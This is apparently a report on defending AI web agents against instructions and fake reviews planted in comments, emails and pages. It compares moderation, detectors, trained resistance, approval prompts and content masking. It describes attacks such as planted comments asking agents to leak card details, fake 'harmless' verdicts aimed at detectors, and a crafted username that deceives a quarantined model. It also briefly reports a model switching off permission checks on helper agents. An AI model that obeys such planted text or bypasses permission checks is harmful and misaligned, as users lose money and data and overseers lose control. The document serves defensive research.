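3. It deletes whatever no reader could see, such as HTML comments, transparent text and invisible characters.
4. The platform serves this cleaned version everywhere, including through its programming interface and in any data it sells to AI companies.

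The third step needs exceptions. Google's rules allow text that appears when a reader opens a section or hovers over an item, and text meant for screen readers. Moderators can check the first two kinds by opening the section or hovering over the item, but the platform would have to show them screen-reader text separately. GitHub would also need to keep the hidden notes that projects leave for their own agents. Since GitHub knows who can edit each project, it could strip hidden text only from outsiders' posts.

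This kind of cleaning doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording the instruction. It would do nothing about visible instructions or false reviews.

Moderators and agents can also see different text even when nothing is hidden. The poster with the dose-tracking app added the link later, so a moderator could have approved the post before it contained the link. Platforms could review a post again when an edit adds a link. A moderator may also leave a dubious claim up because the replies correct it, while an agent that reads only a 25-word search snippet sees the claim without the correction.

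### How fast is fast enough?

Suppose agents read a thread 40 times a day and a moderator removes a planted comment after six hours. By then, agents have read the comment about ten times. If they repeat it half the time, roughly the rate in the tests with a 13-word insertion, about five users receive the attacker's recommendation.

This assumes that agents open the thread directly. If they use a search service, its delays in indexing and deleting posts matter too, so the same six-hour removal can have very different results:

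| How agents reach the comment | Calculation | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| They open the thread directly | 40 × 6/24 | 10 |
| Through a search service that would index it after a day | Removed before indexing | 0 |
| Through a search service that indexes it after an hour and keeps its copy for four days after removal | 40 × (5 + 96)/24 | 168 |

These numbers are invented, but the delays are consistent with those Liu, Hong and colleagues measured. A platform that removes posts within hours might therefore protect agents more by getting search services to delete their copies of those posts quickly than by removing the posts faster.

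Platforms can act very fast when the text itself breaks a rule. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit cut its response time for hateful or violent content from hours to under five seconds. If comments on the example thread were removed that quickly, fewer than one in 400 would be read even once. But a polite recommendation for a supplement breaks no rule that software can recognise from the words alone.

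The Star reports that Reddit's systems caught 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day in early 2026, and that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% from a year earlier. The daily count doesn't show how much spam got through. The 20% fall means that users still saw about four-fifths as much spam as before. This figure also covers only what people saw, which may differ from what agents read.

Attackers can also replace what a platform removes. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company gets brands cited by chatbots, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of the company's posts within a day and that Reddit had since removed some of them. Ahmed's solution was to keep publishing new ones. In the example above, a new comment every six hours would bring exposure back to 40 a day.

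Removing a malicious comment works better if the attacker also loses the account that posted it. If an account costs $5 and agents read its comment ten times before it is removed, the attacker pays 50 cents per reading. Removing the comment in three hours instead of six would halve the number of readings and raise the price of each to $1. That increase could end a campaign to sell cheap supplements, but it would hardly matter to someone trying to steal a password.

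### What Google's policy and US law can reach

On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI answers in its search engine, as PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports. The policy now defines spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". It also lists spammy forum posts and blog comments as examples of user-generated spam.

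Google can rank an offending site lower or remove the site from its results. This works well against someone who builds a site to mislead AI systems, but less well against someone who only has an account, because the penalty falls on the site that hosts the post. Google acknowledges that site owners are often unaware of spam that users post. It could demote a particular Reddit thread, but it is unlikely to remove Reddit from its results because of one supplement company. The policy also has no effect on an agent that uses another search service, opens a page directly or reads email.

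US law can reach the business behind a fake review. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a rule on reviews that took full effect in October 2024. FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) contains the rule's full text and warns companies of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Its main provisions apply to planted reviews as follows:

- A business may not write, create or sell a review by someone who doesn't exist or who never had the experience described. This would cover a tour company that invents a story about a rival abandoning a family.
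- A business may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, whichever company they are about.
- Nobody may knowingly buy or sell fake followers, likes and similar signs of influence for a commercial purpose. Whether bought Reddit votes count is less clear, since the rule concerns the influence of a person or company and votes rank a single post.

A seller who poses as a satisfied customer on Reddit probably breaks the rule. A post in an ordinary Reddit thread may not count as a consumer review, because the rule defines those as posted on a site that is at least partly for reviews. But the rule also covers fake testimonials, meaning promotional messages that people are likely to take for a customer's opinion.

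The main ban on fake reviews applies to businesses, so it doesn't cover a prankster or a thief with nothing to sell. A platform that only hosts the reviews isn't liable under the provisions on buying fake ones. The rule leaves platforms free to moderate. A shop that claims to show all its reviews may not hide the negative ones, but it can remove any it reasonably believes are fake.

The FTC also has to find out who was behind an account, and the penalty comes long after agents have read the review. The law is therefore mostly useful for deterring companies that have a reputation and assets to lose.

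### Can moderation be enough?

Zhang, one of the researchers who tested the 13-word insertion, told 404 Media that moderators can't solve the problem by reading comments. People do recommend good restaurants, and a moderator can't ban a recommendation just because it might mislead a language model. Zhang thinks it is mainly up to AI companies to solve the problem. Platforms could look for suspicious account behaviour instead of judging the words, but a single comment from a well-prepared account may not look suspicious.

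Volunteer community moderators made more than 52% of Reddit's removals in the second half of 2025, according to The Star. Volunteers often know their subject well, as the r/biohackers moderators did, but not every community has enough of them. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* cites research finding that Reddit communities with well-established rules and roles moderate themselves more, while others consistently upvote unreliable material. It also describes an editor who wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia, which nobody exposed for over a decade. An agent that trusts every Reddit thread or Wikipedia article equally will be misled most often where moderation is weakest.

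Critics also doubt that platforms want to solve the problem. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) points out that Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in one quarter and reportedly gets $60 million a year from Google for its posts, yet asks users to prove they are human only when it is already suspicious. The article, an opinion piece, estimates from a vendor's price list that 40 cents' worth of bought votes can lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. Some of those votes may not last, since MediaPost reports that Reddit removes nearly two million fake votes a day. Reddit's incentives also conflict. Checking everyone would put off new users, but advertisers and AI companies pay for its posts partly because they believe people wrote them.

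Enforcement can hurt marketers even when it is late. *Reddit GEO in 2026* (Tousseyn, 2026) describes how the marketing software company Otterly built four Reddit communities for an experiment and filled them with artificial activity. Although Otterly ran the communities itself, Reddit removed all four at once, along with 240 posts that AI systems had cited 474 times. Tousseyn now warns other marketers against the method, which is some evidence of deterrence. But the removal came only after AI systems had cited the posts. Otterly had also published a description of what it did, so Reddit may find it much harder to catch someone who keeps quiet.

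Manic (2026), in *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm*, expects planted posts to lose their value as bought links did. Website owners once paid for links from other sites to rise in Google's results, until Google's Penguin update made many of those links worthless or harmful. The comparison is encouraging, but Google fixed the problem rather than the sites that hosted the links. If AI companies stop relying on suspicious threads, planted posts will reach fewer users even where moderators miss them.

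Platform moderation doesn't help much with private messages and files. An email provider can notice a sender who writes to thousands of strangers, but an attacker who sends one careful email creates no such pattern. A shared document has no community to report it or volunteers to review it, and most users would object to having their documents read this way. Screening therefore has to be automatic, either in the service that delivers the file or in the agent that opens it.

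## Filters and trained resistance in the agent

Some hostile posts will get past moderators, so the agent needs its own defences. Two of these let it keep reading what strangers write. A detector is a separate program that screens text and flags any attack it finds. In trained resistance, developers train the agent's model to ignore instructions in web pages and emails. A product can use both, and can also ask the user before it does anything risky.

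### What a detector reads

A detector may screen individual pieces of text (such as comments), the text of a whole page, or a screenshot. If it checks comments one at a time, the agent can drop a flagged one and keep the rest. A whole page gives the detector more context, but a short instruction is easier to miss among thousands of words. A screenshot includes words inside images and leaves out anything the page hides.

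A detector can miss an attack or flag harmless text. Most detectors look for instructions, so false reviews that contain none usually pass.

In *WAInjectBench*, first released in October 2025, Liu and colleagues ran ten detectors and two combinations of them on text and images from six published attacks. The text included 991 hostile pieces and 2,707 harmless ones. Two text detectors did best:

- PromptArmor asks a general model, in this case GPT-4o, whether the text contains a malicious instruction.
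- DataSentinel asks a small model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably obeyed something in the text instead. The developers trained this model against a simulated attacker.

| Hostile text | Who could plant it | Caught by PromptArmor | Caught by DataSentinel | Caught by at least one of five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and issues | Account holder | 61% | 0% | 61% |
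| Emails and messages | Account holder | 55% | 39% | 71% |
| Captions of altered product photos, with an instruction | Account holder | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Captions of altered product photos, no instruction | Account holder | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| Hidden form elements, with an instruction | Site owner | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Hidden form elements, no instruction | Site owner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pop-ups padded with other text | Site owner | 1% | 0% | 1% |
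| Other pop-ups | Site owner | 96% | 86% | 98% |

Detectors were most reliable at catching attacks that require control of the site. PromptArmor caught 51 of the 84 hostile comments (61%), but with so few comments, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 50% to 71%. All 84 came from WASP, the benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, so the result is weak evidence about comments written in other styles.

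Screenshots worked better for these comments. GPT-4o flagged 93% of the screenshots that contained one and only 0.3% of harmless screenshots. Liu and colleagues think this is because the attacks change how the page looks. That makes sense for pop-ups, but a hostile comment looks much like any other comment, so seeing the instruction next to the rest of the page may have helped more.

Training a detector on one kind of attack doesn't seem to help it catch other kinds. A simple classifier trained on half of the hostile comments caught 90% of the other half, but nothing from any of the other attacks.

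### A hundred harmless comments

PromptArmor raised a false alarm on 0.25% of harmless comments and issues, which was just two out of 806. The five text detectors together flagged 2.5%. These rates sound low, but a page may contain many comments. If each of n comments has an independent chance f of causing a false alarm, then

Pr(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a page of 100 harmless comments triggers at least one alarm 63% of the time. The figure is 22% at PromptArmor's rate and 92% for the five detectors together. The benchmark's pages were much shorter, averaging 6.7 comments or issues, and Liu and colleagues estimate that the combined detectors would wrongly flag 15.5% of these pages.

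False alarms probably cluster on certain sites. People on a programming forum often tell each other to run commands, so a detector may flag many harmless comments there and almost none on a page about headphones. Clustering would lower the share of pages with an alarm but make the detector particularly annoying on some sites.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent does next. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent could stop using a website if the detector flags anything on it. This would make the agent nearly useless on long discussion pages. It would also let a seller keep agents away from a rival's product by posting an obvious attack under it. An agent that removes only the flagged comment avoids both problems. At a 1% false alarm rate, it loses about one harmless comment in 100, which few users would notice.

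Real attacks are also rare, so most alarms will be false. Nakibly and Babo found about one hidden attack for every 3.3 million items on GitHub. At PromptArmor's error rates, screening that many items would produce about 8,000 false alarms and at most one real alarm. Even if attacks were a thousand times more common, only about 7% of alarms would be real. Software could delete all 8,000 flagged comments without much harm, but nobody will carefully review that many alarms to find one attack.

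### A detector trained on posts

In May 2026, Cao, Chen and colleagues released a detector built specifically for web agents, described in *WARD*. It reads the user's request, the page's text and a screenshot, and comes in two small versions with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters.

The detector's 177,585 training examples came from two sources. The researchers added hostile pop-ups, banners and notices to pages from 709 real web addresses to represent attacks that need control of a page. They also built ten imitation platforms, such as social networks, mail services and shops, and placed attacks that need only an account in posts, comments, messages and product descriptions. About half of the examples were harmless, and many of these had harmless text in the same places so that the detector would not learn to flag every pop-up.

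The second source mattered for catching attacks written by account holders. The larger version caught 86% of the WASP attacks when trained only on pop-ups and similar additions, and all of them when trained only on posts and messages.

The table compares detectors on WASP and on Cao and colleagues' test, which used websites and platforms that were not in WARD's training data. Half the examples in that test were harmless, so the false-alarm rates can be calculated from the accuracy figures in the paper.

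| Detector | WASP attacks caught | Attacks caught in WARD's own test | False alarms in WARD's own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARD, smaller version | 100% | 99.6% | 0.9% |
| WebAgentGuard, larger version | 58% | 85% | 1.3% |
| BrowseSafe | 67% | 19% | 0% |
| PromptArmor | 99% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% | 17% |

BrowseSafe, which Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues released in 2025, reads only HTML, so it could not detect attacks that appeared only in the screenshot. This accounts for part of its low score in the third column. It caught 95% of the attacks that used hidden form elements but none of those in two other sets, which were mostly pop-ups. Its training set had 14,700 examples, less than a tenth as many as WARD's.

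PromptArmor's results show that a detector's performance depends heavily on what it reads. In *WAInjectBench* it read one comment at a time, caught 61% of the WASP comments and almost never raised a false alarm. Here it caught 99% of the WASP attacks, but that rate means less because it also flagged nearly half of the harmless examples in WARD's own test. Cao and colleagues may have run PromptArmor on a different model.

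Cao and colleagues also ran WARD alongside working agents. Hostile chat messages succeeded against one Browser Use agent in 73% of tests, and hostile emails in 47%. Warning the agent in its standing instructions lowered these rates only to 67% and 43%, while WARD lowered both to zero.

Over 802 ordinary tasks, the smaller version of WebAgentGuard wrongly flagged only 0.26% of the agent's steps, and the agent completed 0.4% fewer tasks. The larger version flagged 13% of steps overall and 20% on a copy of Reddit, the highest rate for any site. Pages full of strangers' comments may contain more text that resembles an attack.

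The smaller version of WARD took about 2.2 seconds per step on a powerful graphics chip, less time than any of the agents needed to choose an action, so it can run alongside the agent without slowing it down.

### Attackers who adapt to the detector

The catch rates so far mostly come from tests on fixed texts, but an adaptive attacker knows the defence and rewrites the attack to get past it. When Liu and colleagues reworded the WASP comments by hand to remove obvious commands, PromptArmor's catch rate fell from 70% to 36%. Their main test gave a starting figure of 61%, and they don't explain the difference. They also didn't check whether the reworded comments still worked on an agent, so some of the missed attacks may have been harmless.

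*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers who adapt can get past published defences against both jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its own rules, and prompt injection. A defence may therefore stop every known attack only because those attacks were written before it existed.

Cao and colleagues cite this work and tried to make WARD robust in two ways. The first deals with attacks on the detector. A detector built on a language model also reads the attacker's words, so an attacker can include a fake verdict that the page is harmless. Fake verdicts lowered the larger version's catch rate on WASP from 100% to between 46% and 70%, depending on their position. Cao and colleagues then trained the detector on 10,500 examples of attacks on detectors and as many harmless ones, and it again caught every attack, even with fake verdicts that had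 not been in the training data.

The second way is to keep retraining against an attacker that learns:

1. A model writes an attack, using notes on its earlier failures and the detector's own reasoning.
2. Another model checks that the text is a realistic attack.
3. If the detector misses it, the researchers add it to the training data.
4. They retrain the detector and repeat the process with the attacker facing the improved version.

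After this training, the success rate of an attacker with ten attempts fell from 29% to 5.6% against the smaller version and from 22% to 3.1% against the larger one.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the attacks used in both training and testing, so WARD may partly have learned patterns specific to that model's attacks. Cao and colleagues therefore tried a different attacker, based on GPT-5.1, on 1,700 tasks such as answering questions and summarising documents. Its attacks succeeded in about 3% of cases against WARD, compared with 46% against DataSentinel and 92% against PromptArmor. This is encouraging, but they give no false-alarm rate for these tasks, and flagging every document would also have stopped the attacks.

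Ten attempts is also a small number. The attacker almost never succeeded within five attempts, so the success rate was still rising at ten. WARD's model is public, which helps other researchers but also lets an attacker privately test hundreds of versions of a comment and post only one that passes, though that comment would still have to mislead the agent.

### Training the model to resist

To train resistance, developers typically plant instructions in simulated web pages and reward the model for finishing the user's task without obeying them. The agent's model has an advantage over many detectors because its input includes the user's request and the agent's actions so far. But it can also mistake legitimate instructions for an attack, such as the steps in a stranger's installation guide that the user has asked it to follow, within limits.

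Anthropic has published rates for several of its models. They are hard to compare because the settings and number of attempts differ.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Browser, adaptive attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% for the model alone, 1.4% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Computer use, one attempt | 17.8% for the model alone |
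| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, up to 200 attempts | 78.6% for the model alone, 57.1% with added safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | The same Gray Swan test | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from Anthropic, whose attacker combined many techniques already known to work. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures, and that model also resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. The Decoder reported the last three. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists the browser test among the tests that used adaptive attackers.

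Later models seem at least as resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, reported that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an outside injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances.

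Zero successes in 129 scenarios is a large improvement on 2025, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%. They weren't random, because Anthropic chose them, and real attackers look for whatever the tests left out. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 1 September 2026) reports that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts by asking it to summarise a web page. Anthropic replied that the agent was working as designed. This result doesn't contradict the browser figure, because the attacker controlled the whole page and the target was a coding agent. But the browser figure alone isn't enough to judge the risk to an agent that both browses and runs code.

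Seip and colleagues disguised attacks on GPT-5.6-Luna as part of the user's task and found a 38% success rate with three attempts per task. This is still the most useful recent rate for OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes.

### One post, many agents

A low success rate protects an individual user much better than it protects all of an agent's users as a group. Suppose a post has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each agent that reads it. A user whose agent reads the post once is very probably safe. But if 5,000 agents read it, the attacker can expect about five victims from that single post and has a better than 99% chance of at least one.

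That calculation assumes that each reading is independent of the others, which is probably wrong. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once after about 15 attempts. The real figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been easy to attack and others very hard. Similarly, a particular post may fail against nearly every copy of a model or work against a large share of them.

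The average success rate is a poor guide to the harm one post can do. For an attacker who practises in private, the success rate after many attempts indicates how likely they are to find a version that works. The number of victims depends on how often that version works again, which the laboratories' headline rates don't measure. Syros and colleagues did repeat their attacks, but on much older models.

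Detectors and trained resistance can each stop attacks that the other misses, but combining them may help less than their separate error rates suggest. A detector that misses 5% of attacks and a model that obeys 2% would together let through only 0.1% if their failures were independent. But text that sounds like helpful advice may get past both for the same reason. In the Opus 4.6 tests, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter.

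### Asking the user

A confirmation prompt can stop an attack that has gotten past both the detector and the model. The agent asks the user to approve the action before it pays, sends a message or deletes a file. This works best when the action is clearly out of place, as in the smart-home attacks on Gemini, and less well when the attacker has changed only a detail of the user's request, such as the recipient of an email or the brand of headphones.

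Frequent approval prompts also teach people to approve without reading. Suppose an agent asks 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 results from an attack. The user will see a real attack about once every 500 days, and until then "yes" will nearly always have been the right answer. Some people turn the prompts off, as in most of the coding sessions that passed through the decoy relays.

False alarms make this worse if the agent passes each one to its user. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, an ordinary task took about 9.5 steps. At WebAgentGuard's false-alarm rate, the user would have to dismiss more than one warning per task, compared with about one every 40 tasks at WARD's rate. A detector with many false alarms could therefore also weaken the confirmation step.

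Developers can make an agent ask for approval less often by exempting actions that are easy to undo, such as opening a page on the same site or adding a product to the cart. The agent should still ask before paying, deleting files, or sending private data to someone new, and the request should show exactly what will happen. "Send this passcode as a public reply on Reddit?" gives the user a much better chance of spotting an attack than "Allow the agent to continue?"

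The program around the model should enforce the approval prompt, because the model can be wrong about what the user has approved. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it cannot verify. Anthropic's monitoring also found very rare cases in which the model started helper agents with permission checks switched off. It was trying to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no malicious intent. But if an agent can switch off the checks, a stranger's comment could persuade it to do so.

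## Marking who wrote each part of a page and isolating it

Detectors and trained models assess a stranger's text after a model has read it. Developers can instead keep that text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions. This requires the software around the model to identify which parts of a page came from strangers.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures can establish who published a text and whether anyone has altered it since. If a marketplace signs every review with a secret key, anyone with the matching public key can check that the marketplace signed exactly those words. The check fails if even one character has changed. Content credentials do much the same for photos, videos and documents by attaching a signed record of who issued the file and often of later edits.

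A signature doesn't prove that the words are true or that their author means well. If Eve opens an account and posts a review telling agents to reply with the user's card details, the marketplace will sign it like any other review. The signature will be valid because the review came from the marketplace and nobody altered it. A made-up story about a tour guide who abandoned a family would also get a valid signature, and so would a post from a stolen account.

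Signatures are more useful against attackers who forge or alter content than against account-holder attackers, who don't need to do either. If model providers signed their answers and agents checked the signatures, a hostile relay could no longer swap one package name for another unnoticed. A supplier's signature on a PDF would confirm where it came from even after a colleague forwarded it. A signature would add little to Eve's review, because the useful fact is that the site's operator didn't write it, and the site's records already show this by storing the review under a customer's account.

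### Marks for text that users post

The web already has one mark for user-generated content (UGC). A site can add rel="ugc" to a link to tell search engines that a user posted it. According to Ahrefs' *UGC Link Attribute*, the mark dates from 2019. Google recommends it for links in places such as comments, and its search engine generally doesn't follow links that carry it.

This mark does little to protect an agent. It covers only links, not the words around them, so a hostile instruction without a link is unmarked. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, found the mark on less than 1% of websites, though many of the others presumably have no comments to mark.

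Some newer marks record how far AI was involved in writing the text, rather than who wrote it. In January 2026, Weekly (2026) proposed an HTML attribute that does this for each part of a page, with values from "none" to "autonomous". If Eve typed her review by hand, its correct value would be "none".

The closest thing to a UGC mark for agents is untrustedContentHint, a field in WebMCP. WebMCP is a proposed way for a site to offer its functions to agents as named tools, so that an agent can call a search function instead of finding the search box. The Web Machine Learning community group has published it as a draft, but it is not yet a web standard. Chrome (2026) advises site developers to set the field on any tool that returns users' posts or data from outside. Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, defines the field as a hint that the tool's output may contain untrusted content.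 The hint applies to the whole tool, so if one tool returns a product's price and its reviews together, the agent can't tell from the hint which part a stranger wrote.

In separate advice to agent developers, Chrome (2026) suggests two ways of presenting such output to the model. The agent's software can put the text between special tags, which adds little overhead but fails if an attacker guesses the closing tag. Or it can convert the text to Base64, an encoding that makes text unreadable at a glance and about 33% longer, and tell the model to treat the decoded text only as information. An attacker can't break out of the encoding, but the model still reads the attacker's words after decoding them. Ye and colleagues found that models respond more to how a text sounds than to its tag, which is a reason not to rely on either method alone.

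The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, acknowledge that hints like these have limits, since a tool labelled read-only can still delete files. They distinguish hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which software enforces. A hint can still be useful if the program around the model acts on it. For example, once a tool has returned strangers' text, the program could require approval for anything that might send private data out. In March 2026, the maintainers were considering five proposals for further hints, including one on trust and sensitivity from GitHub and OpenAI.

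Sites may also have reasons to apply marks dishonestly. In W3C's *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), the minutes of a meeting of web developers, one participant pointed out that publishers who don't want AI systems on their sites would like to mark all their articles as untrusted and all their advertisements as trusted.

A second participant thought hints were harmless if they only steer agents away from text. But a third warned that a shop could mark its real price as unsafe and cover it with a transparent button that charges agents more.

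### Hiding what strangers wrote

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* presents UCM, a system in which software enforces the marks. Trust labels mark each region of a page as coming from the operator or from someone else. The site's owner writes these labels as selectors, which are rules such as "every element of the class review-text". The researchers wrote selectors by hand for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit, and needed only 15–30 per site.

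UCM then works in three steps:

1. Software in the browser replaces each untrusted region with a placeholder such as "id: review:3". The agent still sees the layout, the buttons and the operator's own text.
2. If the agent needs something from a hidden region, it sends a question to a quarantined model, which can read the region but has no tools. The agent also specifies the type of answer it wants: true or false, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one choice from a list that the agent wrote.
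3. The software passes the answer back only if it fits that type. The quarantined model also writes out its reasoning, but the agent never sees it.

The agent can ask at most five questions about each region, and a list of possible answers can have at most ten options. Five answers chosen from such lists carry at most 5 × log₂ 10 ≈ 17 bits, about enough to spell three letters. Dates and numbers from a wide range can carry more, but the agent still receives them as dates and numbers.

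### One hostile review

Suppose a user wants the headphones under $200 with the best reviews for noise cancelling. A $180 pair has 12 reviews. The seller wrote one of them, telling AI systems to buy this pair immediately and post the user's card details as a reply.

The agent receives the price, the "add to cart" button and 12 placeholders for the reviews. In a separate call for each review, it has the quarantined model classify the writer's opinion of the noise cancelling as good, bad or not mentioned. The seller's review may completely deceive the model that reads it, but that model has no card details and no reply button. The software rejects any answer that contains an instruction, so the most the seller can get from the model is an answer of "good".

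The agent might therefore count six favourable reviews instead of five. Masking has reduced the attack from an instruction that could have stolen card details to a fake review, which UCM doesn't try to detect.

### What masking costs

The researchers tested UCM on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. Half of the tasks required reading strangers' text. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking raised the median cost per task by 5% to 84%, although about 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the agent had less clutter to look through.

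On a real copy of GitLab, agents could still do most of 41 kinds of task, but they declared four impossible. All four needed free text from a hidden region, such as the names of a project's main contributors. UCM lets the quarantined model return such text if the user approves it first. This made the four kinds of task possible again, but a user who approves text without reading it lets through anything an attacker wrote there.

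To test security, the researchers used WASP's 12 attack goals on GitLab. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the researchers wrote less conspicuous ones and changed the user's task to require the agent to read the issue containing the attack.

| Defence (agent using Claude Sonnet 4) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 17% ± 8 |
| A warning in the agent's instructions | 8% ± 8 |
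| UCM with one region wrongly labelled as trusted | 6% ± 5 |
| UCM | 0% |

Twelve attacks are too few to rank the first three rows with confidence. The zero is more convincing because, as long as every label is correct, the design prevents the agent from receiving an attacker's instruction as text, no matter how it is worded.

### Who applies the labels

A site's owner is well placed to label its pages because the site's developers know which parts display users' posts. OpenAI already asks site owners to add descriptive tags to their pages so that its Atlas browser can use the pages more reliably, and owners could add trust labels in the same way.

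Iqbal doubts that this will happen, because sites have been slow to adopt even established protections. Site owners also may not know everything on their pages, because advertisers and other outside companies run scripts that add or change elements after the page loads. On 1,270 real home pages, standard browser records wrongly listed the site itself as the source of 58.7% of the elements that such companies had created or changed.

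This is a bigger problem for advertisements than for reviews, which the site stores itself. Iqbal's own system, INTACT, has the opposite weakness because it records which script wrote each element but trusts what the site's server delivers, which would normally include the reviews. INTACT limits the damage by showing the model one element at a time, so a review's text can't influence what the agent does with a button elsewhere. In tests, 12.8% of attacks got through its planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional one, and those that did could at most trigger a request for the user's consent. But these attacks came from third parties on the page, and a link in a review might not trigger the same request.

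If an owner provides no labels, a model can try to infer them. UCM first replaces all the text on the page with its length, so an attacker's words can't influence the labelling. A model then proposes selectors from the remaining structure and gets two more rounds to add any it missed. The researchers compared the results with their own labels, counting kinds of element (such as "comment text") rather than individual elements.

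| Site | Correctly hidden | Hidden unnecessarily | Missed | Share of untrusted kinds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 78.4% | 15.8% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Reddit | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GitLab | 72.4% | 19.2% | 8.5% | 10.5% |

The last column is calculated from the others. Booking is difficult because most of its class names are meaningless strings of characters. On GitLab, the system misses one kind in ten. This is a serious gap because its guarantee depends on missing none, and one missed kind may appear dozens of times on a page.

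Prismata, a system by Villa, Tan and colleagues, depends less on every label being right. For each button or link, it shows a model only the chain of page elements that contain it and asks whether the user's task requires that button or link. A hostile review elsewhere on the page can't affect that decision. If the task requires reading reviews, the agent can read them but can't click anything inside them.

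They checked how often strangers' text appears in such a chain. Of 90,408 examples from real pages, 1.2% contained something the agent could click or fill in, and in all but 94 of these cases an earlier clue, such as a "Reviews" heading, showed that strangers' text was coming. In their main tests, Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. The attacks were pop-ups urging the agent to click, so these results are better evidence about hostile advertisements than about comments.

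### False answers of the right type

Even with perfect labels, an attacker may get the quarantined model to give a false answer that fits the requested type. The harm depends on the question. If the agent asks whether a reviewer liked the headphones, a false answer does no more harm than a false review. If it asks which of several accounts belongs to the user's colleague, a false answer can give an attacker access to the user's work.

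*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* describes such a case. A user asks the agent to add stefan01 to a project as a developer. The agent types "stefan" into the member search and gets a list of hidden usernames. It asks the quarantined model about the first one, "Is this username stefan01?" But an attacker has registered that username, which begins with "stefan" and is long enough to include a message claiming to be the right person. The message misleads the quarantined model into answering "true", and the agent gives the attacker access to the project.

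This counts as outcome manipulation, but the damage is much the same as in WASP, where one hijacking goal is to add the attacker to a project. This attack is harder to carry out because the attacker has to predict both the task and what the agent will search for.

The researchers found this case by asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 what an attacker could do on GitLab with complete control of the quarantined model's answers. Most of the attacks it found would only waste the agent's time or make it give up. The other dangerous one steered the agent to the wrong project. Both dangerous attacks work because the agent stops at the first "true". The researchers suggest, but didn't test, asking about every candidate and treating two positive answers as a sign of tampering. This should catch a false match listed beside the real one, but an attacker could still use a false match to stop the task.

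### Hiding everything and checking what comes out

Seip and colleagues object that even one bit can be enough to misdirect an agent, so limiting the type of an answer doesn't make it safe to act on. Unlike UCM, their system, SA-CUA, hides everything by default and reveals content only when there is reason to trust it. It also checks an answer against an independent source before the agent can act on it.

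A model proposes rules for revealing the parts of each kind of page that the operator wrote, using only the page's structure with the text removed. A second step tests the broader rules on the real page and drops any that also cover users' text. This step has to read the text, so an attacker might trick it into keeping a bad rule, but the step can't add new rules. Ordinary software then applies the rules while the agent works. A missing rule hides some of the operator's text from the agent, whereas in UCM a missing rule shows the agent a stranger's text.

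Seip and colleagues compared the two approaches on their hand-labelled web pages:

| Labelling method | Model that wrote the rules | Strangers' free text left visible | Trusted elements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCM | Qwen3.8-27B | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| UCM | GPT-5.6-Luna | 36.7% | 4.7% |
| SA-CUA | Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 76.9% |
| SA-CUA | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 56.3% |

UCM does much worse here than in its own tests, where it missed at most about a tenth of untrusted kinds. The two tests used different models and definitions of untrusted content, and this one covered 18 web domains instead of three sites. It also counted every visible element, so missing one common kind raises the miss rate much more. Even so, the gap is too large to rely on UCM's inferred labels for a guarantee. SA-CUA scores zero but hides more than half of what the agent could safely have seen.

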